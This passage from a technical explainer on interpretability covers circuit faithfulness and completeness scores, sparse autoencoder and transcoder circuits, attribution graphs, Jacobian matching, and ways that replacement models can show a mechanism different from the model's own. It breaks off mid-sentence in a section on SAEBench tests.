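If the target is 3.3 with only the circuit intact, 4.0 in the whole model and 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. The circuit accounts for 80 per cent of the nodes' total effect on the target.

The completeness test instead ablates the circuit, leaves everything else intact, and applies the same formula. If the target falls to 0.85, the score is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. The best score is 0, which means the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour alone.

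A circuit can do well on either test and still omit a latent that helps determine the target. The table shows three cases in which two latents, each with a value of 1, determine the target. The circuit contains only the first latent, and ablation sets a latent to zero.

| How the latents combine | Faithfulness (best: 1) | Completeness score (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Their effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
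| Both are needed | 0 | 0 |

If a set omits one of two latents, only the completeness test detects the omission when either latent is enough to produce the behaviour, and only the faithfulness test detects it when both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate. It also describes a third, the ADDER gate, and compares circuit-finding methods by which gates they recover.

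Marks and colleagues reproduced most of the behaviour with latent circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B, using test sentences that had played no part in finding the circuits. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to reproduce half of it. Removing only a few nodes from the latent circuits eliminated the behaviour. Because reproducing the behaviour takes far more nodes than eliminating it, a completeness score near 0 shows that a circuit contains something essential to the behaviour, but not that it contains everything needed to reproduce it.

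These scores cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit. Early latents tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences Marks and colleagues used to find the circuits. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the models first recognise whether a noun is singular or plural.

The comparison with neurons is also less favourable to SAEs than it looks. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including those that aren't outputs of an MLP's nonlinearity. In later experiments on subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 true MLP neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour. A small circuit of latents is therefore not by itself evidence that an SAE has found better units than the model's own neurons.

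### What people read from a circuit

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for their case study because a circuit of 500 nodes is hard to read. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause then had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both. In both models, some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the end of the clause, and the circuit carried the information about number to that point. This explanation of agreement is plausible, but the nodes that people labelled account for only about a fifth of the effect.

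Another experiment tested whether the latents' labels were good enough to act on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to tell the professions apart. They found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier, and a person who inspected the latents judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The share of its answers that matched the subject's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. Ablating 55 latents chosen with the help of labelled, balanced data gave the same accuracy. The labels therefore predicted the effect of removing the latents quite well, though this doesn't establish how the classifier combined them.

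### Error terms as nodes

Errors build up in a circuit made only of latents, as they do when researchers splice in several SAEs at once. Marks and colleagues therefore keep each error term as a node in the circuit and estimate its effect, so a researcher can see how much of the behaviour depends on the errors.

However, an error term is a vector, while a latent is a single number, so counting each as one node makes circuits with error terms look smaller than they are. For this reason, Marks and colleagues also tested circuits without error terms. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the models and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less damage. In Pythia, the errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations, so explained variance greatly understated their importance for this task.

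The damage doesn't prove that the errors contain something no latent represents, since restoring a few later latents undid similar damage in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms tended to account for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and they suggest measuring an SAE's quality by this share.

### A supervised dictionary as a benchmark

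Faithfulness is hard to interpret without knowing what score a good dictionary could get. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built such a dictionary for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The right answer in this task is the name that appears only once, such as "Mary" in the earlier example. Previous research had found that the model uses three facts about the sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

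Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary has one direction for each possible value of each fact. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three directions, one for each fact. They then ran the same tests on this dictionary and their SAEs, using groups of attention heads that have the same function in the task.

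**Sufficiency and necessity.** The sufficiency score is the model's logit difference between the two names when it runs on the reconstructions, divided by its ordinary logit difference of about 3.3. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation and the error term. If the error term contains nothing useful, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average:

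necessity = 1 − |d(average + error) − d(average)| / |d(original) − d(average)|

where d is the average logit difference. With values of 0.9, 0.3 and 3.3, the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, because the error term by itself restores a fifth of the lost performance. A dictionary could pass the sufficiency test and fail this one if the errors repeated information that the reconstruction also contained.

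The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind did somewhat worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did notably worse than those. The web-text SAEs weren't especially good, as most recovered only 40 to 90 per cent of the loss on ordinary text, and Makelov and colleagues had not tuned them exhaustively.

The next test, control, checks whether changing a few latents can change one fact without changing the others. To change "Mary" to "Anna", a researcher subtracts the supervised direction for "Mary" and adds the one for "Anna". With an SAE, an algorithm picks up to k latents to remove or add so that the activation comes as close as possible to that of a real sentence about Anna. The edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the real activation.

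Edits can be accurate even when the SAE has not separated the three facts. If an SAE had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, swapping one latent for another would always work, but it would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

Supervised edits agreed with the real activations in more than 80 per cent of cases. In the 2024 experiments, the SAEs trained on the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but needed to change more latents. The web-text SAEs often needed to change 32 or more, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose decoder directions were fixed at random values.

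Those were ordinary ReLU SAEs. For the version of the paper published in 2025, Makelov and colleagues also trained gated and TopK SAEs on the task, and these were competitive with the supervised dictionary when edits could change only two latents. The conditions were favourable, since the TopK SAEs were trained only on sentences built from the task's templates and had exactly three active latents, the same number as the supervised dictionary. The result shows that an SAE can separate these facts without labels for them, but it isn't evidence that an SAE trained on ordinary text does so.

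**Interpretation.** Finally, Makelov and colleagues looked for latents whose activity matched a simple property of the sentence, such as "the answer is Mary". Many latents matched a property with an F1 score above 0.8. The properties also had some causal meaning, because keeping only the latents that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. Edits that used only the best-matching latents were not much worse than edits that could use any latent, at least for SAEs trained on the task.

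The benchmark also showed that the SAEs systematically omitted some information the model uses. One attention head uses both names, and removing either from its input changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned latents for many values of one name but few for the other, whose supervised directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer directions, the SAEs learned more latents for the other name. An SAE trained on squared error can therefore miss information the model uses because equally important information takes up slightly more of the activation.

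The method requires knowing beforehand which facts the model uses, and earlier researchers had to do a lot of work to establish this for one simple task. An SAE that divided the task in another valid way could pass the first test but might do badly on the others.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. They start from a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders take the place of every MLP. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents. They tested it on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with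 less than 80 per cent confidence, and its top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of them.

That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model with two corrections. They add the reconstruction error back to each MLP output, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The local model therefore reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly, however good or bad the transcoders are.

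With attention frozen, each latent's pre-activation is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If a latent receives 1.5 from an earlier latent, 0.8 from a token and −0.3 from an error term, its pre-activation is 2.0. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and its nodes are the active latents, the tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error terms have no incoming edges, so whatever led to them is missing from the graph.

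The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own letter, but "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where the model attends, an effect the method can't trace.

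### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error terms. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. This score differs from the completeness of a circuit, and here higher is better.

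Suppose the output gets 90 per cent of its input from one latent and 10 per cent from an error term, and the latent gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. The completeness score is higher, between 0.5 and 0.9, because it counts all of the output's input from the latent as explained, even though half of the latent's own input comes from an error term.

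For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for two replacements of the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents:

| Replacement | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The values in the first column are nearly equal, so the large difference in the second is probably mostly due to path length. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps, but only 41 per cent after four. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, which raises the replacement score whether or not the model's own computation takes as few steps.

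The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. On another acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the paper show even less of the graph. They are not scored because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem".

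### Checking the graph against the original model

Neither score measures whether the graph's mechanism matches the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues test this by changing latents in the original model and checking whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. In most of these experiments, they set a group of latents to the negative of their usual values, which is a larger change than ablation and uses values the transcoder could never produce.

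The results mostly agreed with the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in its graph computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 in "36" changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, because 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the latents for the 9 in "59" gave 91, when we would expect 92 by the same reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

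They also compared the influence between pairs of latents in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier latent on the later one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes to the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. With larger dictionaries, the effects matched slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size, although reconstruction and graph scores were better.

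Individual steps in a graph are therefore reasonable hypotheses, but a long chain of steps is much less certain. Ameisen and colleagues use the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test. But they also kept attention patterns frozen when they changed latents in the original model, so these tests don't cover effects that work by redirecting attention.

### Scores depend on how one ablates

Circuit scores can also change a great deal with the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which consists of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The researchers who found it had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Depending on the method, Miller and colleagues measured scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent for the same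 circuit:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions at which the circuit uses them.

The test that best matched the original claim used specific connections at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100 per cent. A circuit that outperforms the whole model on a task probably leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

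The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Averaging percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide sentences on which the circuit fails. Makelov and colleagues also divide averages, but report that the logit differences in their experiments stayed close to the mean.

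Different kinds of ablation test for different things, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that any one kind is correct. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and by this test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the information about position, so by that test the connection does belong. Three automatic methods that used the first kind of ablation had seemed to fail on such programs because researchers had compared their results with the correct circuit for the second kind. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for the first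 kind.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that a circuit should be able to perform its task in isolation, and that KL over the whole vocabulary is the wrong test of this. It reports that circuits found by earlier patching methods performed poorly in isolation. KL is a sensible measure for a spliced model that is meant to replace the original on all text, but a circuit for verb agreement needn't reproduce the probabilities of unrelated words.

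Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to fit the claim and describing it exactly. If a circuit is defined by its connections, the test should ablate connections. A researcher should ablate to zero if the claim includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Ablating to averages over sentences from the task leaves that mechanism intact, so it tests only how the model selects the right name. Marks and colleagues also ablate to averages, so their 100 nodes in Pythia-70M account for how the model selects between two forms of a verb, but not for why it predicts a verb at all.

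## Can a replacement give the right outputs by a different mechanism?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. An attribution graph built from that transcoder would show the transcoder's steps instead of the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of this.

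### From describing activations to replacing computation

An SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed, and the model's own layers still perform the rest of the computation. Badly chosen latents can make that computation hard to follow, but they don't replace it. A transcoder, however, replaces an MLP, and researchers read its latents as steps in the computation.

Researchers who use transcoders accept the risk of a different mechanism because MLPs are hard to trace in any other way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one SAE latent on another through an MLP therefore changes from input to input. In attribution graphs built from transcoders, by contrast, the contributions add up.

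A transcoder has limited room to use a different mechanism from the model's, because it is trained to match the MLP's output at its own layer after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same program. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data may have learned a different function from the MLP's and so may fail on other inputs.

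Having to reproduce a function may also help transcoders find the right units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs on a test model whose MLP units write known directions. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. The paper suggests that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using directions that play no part in the mechanism. However, the transcoder was still far from exact, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

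### A unit that memorises one input

The original layer in Olah's example outputs the absolute value of every coordinate. It needs two units per coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The inputs are sparse. Each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the original units. Olah then makes one particular input appear again and again in the data:

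p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

Three of the original units are active on p. A transcoder can produce the same output with one unit that has the value ReLU(p·x − 2) and writes the direction p. When x = p, p·x is 3, so the unit's value is 1 and its output is exactly right. The table gives the first three coordinates for p and some similar inputs.

| Input | Value of the unit | Output of the unit alone | True output |
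|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Other units can partly correct the error. Olah's trained transcoder still had a unit for each of the three coordinates, but rotated so that it was inactive on p. For example, ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃) is zero on p but equals x₁ when x₁ is positive and the other two are zero. With such a unit for each coordinate, the output at (1, 1, 0.5) becomes (0.75, 0.75, 0.5), which is closer but still wrong. Few random inputs in sparse data have three large coordinates, so training does little to correct the remaining error.

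Such units form only if an input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the loss rewards sparsity. Olah varied how often p occurs and the penalty per active unit, and found that their product determines whether the unit appears. This makes sense because the unit reduces the number of active units by two each time p occurs, which lowers the total penalty in proportion to that product.

Language models probably memorise some text, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for that text. In this example, however, the original layer treats p like any other input, so only the transcoder has memorised it.

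### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. At p, the rows for the first three coordinates are

original layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

memorising unit: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, but raising any of the transcoder's three inputs raises all three of its outputs. The two produce the same outputs at p, but their different slopes show that those outputs have different causes.

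Comparing weights directly would work less well than comparing Jacobians, because networks with different weights can have the same mechanism. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves both the layer's outputs and its Jacobian unchanged. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum over active units of each unit's output weights times its input weights, so it also reflects which units are active together.

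Olah therefore adds a term to the transcoder's training loss, a method called Jacobian matching:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

At p this is 6 for the memorising unit, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take too much compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results is enough. With the vector (1, −1, 0), the original layer gives (1, −1, 0) and the memorising unit gives (0, 0, 0). Averaged over many random vectors, this comparison measures the same difference as comparing the full matrices. When Olah trained with the extra term, the memorising unit disappeared, although the units for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

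A transcoder could also match the slopes without changing its mechanism, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a unit could compute ReLU(x₂ − 0.99) and subtract the result from the first output. At p its value is only 0.01, so it barely affects the output or an L1 penalty, but it cancels the first output's false dependence on x₂. With a few such units, a test at p could miss the memorising unit. Olah observed tricks of this general kind and found that a penalty closer to counting active units made them less of a problem.

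Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model represents a feature with ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian has one large component for the active feature and, according to Olah, nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. A good sparse description would leave out the small ones. Olah describes the note as preliminary and has low confidence in all its claims. The example proves that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

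### What Jacobians show in language models

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen et al., 2025) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLP in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. Their agreement appeared to get worse as the transcoders became larger. The paper also describes latents that perform addition like a lookup table, with separate latents for cases such as numbers ending in 6 and 9. Other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation could handle many additions at once. If so, the lookup table gives the right answers by a different mechanism from the model's.

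A transcoder's sparsity also limits how closely its Jacobian can match the MLP's. Each active latent reads one direction and writes one direction, so 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond to thousands. Lindsey and colleagues trained units that each apply a whole linear transformation when active. At the same L0, these units matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did.

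In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked which latents are responsible for the agreement. They separated out the "neuron-like" latents, whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone reached about the same value, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Neuron-like latents made up roughly 64 per cent of latent activity there, so the gap is much larger than their share of activity would explain.

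The figure of 0.3 is harder to interpret than the comparison between the two groups. This transcoder has about 47 active latents per token, and the model's activations have 2,560 dimensions. If the MLP were equally sensitive in every direction, no set of 47 latents could score above √(47/2,560), or 0.14. The real MLP must be more sensitive in some directions than others, which raises this limit. We don't know by how much, so we can't say how bad 0.3 is.

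Two other results support the distinction between neuron-like latents and the rest. In a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, only the neuron-like latents had strong causal effects, and ablating their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced each MLP with its most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This gave a lower KL than transcoders did but left more variance unexplained, so some of what the transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

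### Keeping the original MLP

One can study an MLP's computation sparsely without replacing it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the MLP's input x and another on its output y. The original MLP stays between them, so the path from one set of latents to the other is

input latents → first decoder → original MLP → second encoder → output latents

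The Jacobian J of this path contains the effect of a small change in each input latent on each output latent. Ordinary SAEs give few active latents on both sides, but any of the input latents may affect any of the output latents. Farnik and colleagues add a penalty on these effects:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) · Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

With 32,000 latents in each SAE, J has about a billion entries per token. However, TopK leaves only k latents active on each side, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. In one timing test, training the pair took 72 minutes, slightly more than the 66 minutes it would take to train two ordinary SAEs separately.

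On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. At a moderate strength, it raised the spliced model's loss only slightly and left automated interpretability scores about the same. At high strengths, it made the SAEs worse, mainly the one on the output.

The penalty might produce sparse connections in any network, even an untrained one. Farnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. The connections were sparser in the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty made a larger difference there. Earlier work had found that SAEs on trained and random models get roughly equal interpretability scores, so sparsity of connections distinguishes trained models from random ones better than those scores do. The result suggests that training gives MLPs some sparse structure, although the penalty can still exaggerate how sparse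 it is.

A slope near zero shows only that small changes have no effect. To check larger changes, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from individual input latents, whose median value was 2.5. The slope predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of pairs of input and output latents. This figure covers only latents that were already active, so it leaves out output latents that switch on after an intervention. Those latents caused most of the error in Li's experiments on TopK SAEs. Many of the pairs may also be almost unconnected, which would make their changes easy to predict.

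Because the MLP remains in place, it can't introduce a false mechanism such as Olah's memorising unit. But its input is a reconstruction, and the latents on either side of it may still not match the model's features. The method also covers only a single MLP of an older design, so it can't show how a model combines steps from several layers.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether this lets them skip steps. They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand to compute

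(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them into the answer, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 and the answer is 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0, so the answer is 0.

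With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without any active latents at the second. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The resulting graph connects the inputs to the intermediate values e, f, g and h and to the answer, but it doesn't connect the intermediate values to the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover this second step.

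The training loss favors this shortcut. Following the model's steps requires active latents at both layers, whereas a latent that is already active at the first layer can write to the second with little increase in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, there is no increase. In some cross-layer transcoders, the penalty also depends on the length of each latent's decoder directions, joined into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four latents that each write to one layer would add 4.

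A lookup table is cheap in this model because there are only 16 possible inputs. Language models have far more, and a shortcut through several layers might need too many latents to be worthwhile. The evidence from real models is suggestive:

- In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout.
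- In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all the influence on the top prediction to latents in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally.
- When the same model completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to them and suggests pure memorisation.

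Lange and colleagues suppressed the verb latents, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same happened with an invented licence, so the latents aren't specific to memorised text. But this kind of steering doesn't establish that the per-layer graph is right. Different groups also trained the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma, so other differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

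Ameisen and colleagues had seen a similar problem in their graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. This simplification is useful if later layers only strengthen the same feature. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction, so if the model does use it, that graph is wrong about the mechanism.

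### What could reveal a changed mechanism

One reader asked Lange and colleagues for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the model give very different outputs, and suggested numbers other than 1 and −1. The reader thought a false mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions outside the training data. One of the researchers replied that two different mechanisms could give the same outputs even there. For example, multiplying by repeated addition gives the same answers as the method taught in school for all whole numbers.

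The Boolean model itself can illustrate this reply. The following four units compute its answer in one step when we add up their values:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3), ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

The shortcut gives the same outputs as the two-step model on all 16 training inputs and on every other input with coordinates between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the outputs can differ. At (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), for example, the two-step model gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The table compares the tests that could detect this shortcut or Olah's memorising unit.

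| Test | Memorising unit | One-step Boolean shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the training input | Same at p | Same on all 16 inputs |
| Outputs on new inputs | Different at (1, 1, 0.5) | Same between −1 and 1, different at (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) |
| Slopes from input to final output | Different at p | Same at (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Changing a value between the layers | Not possible, as there is only one layer | Different |

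The last test sets g to zero after the first layer on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The model's answer falls from 1 to 0 because the second layer uses g. The shortcut's answer stays at 1 because the shortcut computes it directly from the inputs. Slopes across the whole network don't reveal this difference, but slopes across the second layer do, because that layer's output depends on g in the model but not in the shortcut.

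In a language model, researchers can look for the same fault by blocking the information that one layer passes to another. The behaviour should largely survive if later layers only strengthen a feature, but fail if they compute something new from it. If it fails, a graph that leaves out this computation is wrong. The right information to block is hard to find, because features in a real model don't each have a separate set of coordinates as they do in the Boolean model.

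Broader perturbation tests don't clearly favour per-layer transcoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the original model's changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest versions these errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. These results are averages over many perturbations, so a transcoder could score well and still skip the one step a researcher cares about.

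## Do benchmark scores pick out better SAEs?

Researchers who design a new kind of SAE usually compare it with older kinds on a benchmark. The standard one is *SAEBench*, which has eight tests. One measures loss recovered, and the other seven examine the latents. Karvonen and colleagues used it to score more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* gives no overall score, because any weighting of the eight tests would be arbitrary.

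### Tests of what activates a latent

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, researchers find the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They train a classifier on those k latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, accuracy is high only if a single latent's value reliably separates the two groups of texts.

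Automated interpretation tests whether latents have accurate labels. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. A second model then gets the description and 14 other texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random texts, on which most latents are inactive. A model that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71 per cent of the time, so a score of 84 per cent is only about 13 points higher than that.

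The final score is an average over 1,000 randomly chosen latents, so it can miss the ones that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the sum of all coefficients on an input. The ten most frequently active latents together made up 7.8 per cent of the sum in the median SAE, and over 30 per cent in some. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 would usually contain none of these ten. Latents with large shares were also harder to interpret than others and more often nearly duplicated another latent.

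### Measuring absorption

An SAE's training encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this activation. But if the latent for "short" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), that latent can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of 1.41. L0 falls from 2 to 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The latent for "starts with S" is then inactive on "short" but still active on other words that start with S.

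To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each first letter on the model's activations and treat its direction, p, as the true direction of the feature. They identify the main latents for the letter by sparse probing. A latent with value a and decoder direction d contributes a · (d · p) along the true direction. On tokens where the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, they calculate

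absorption = contribution of other latents / contribution of all these latents

counting only other latents that contribute in the right direction. In the example, the latent for "short" contributes 1.41 · 0.71 = 1 and the main latent contributes 0, so absorption is complete. If they contributed 0.75 and 0.25, the score would be 0.75. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the classifier gets right.

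A low absorption score doesn't always mean an SAE is good. In the first release of the benchmark, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than other kinds. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They think ReLU SAEs scored low at first because many of their latents never activated, and latents that never activate can't absorb anything.

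### Tests that change the latents

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity without altering others. For example, a researcher copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". A training procedure selects the latents to copy. The score is the average of how well the edit makes the intended change (cause) and how well it leaves other facts unchanged (isolation). A supervised method scores 0.87, and Gemma Scope SAEs score about 0.7.

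Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates Marks and colleagues' experiment with the biographies of male professors and female nurses. Researchers set the N latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

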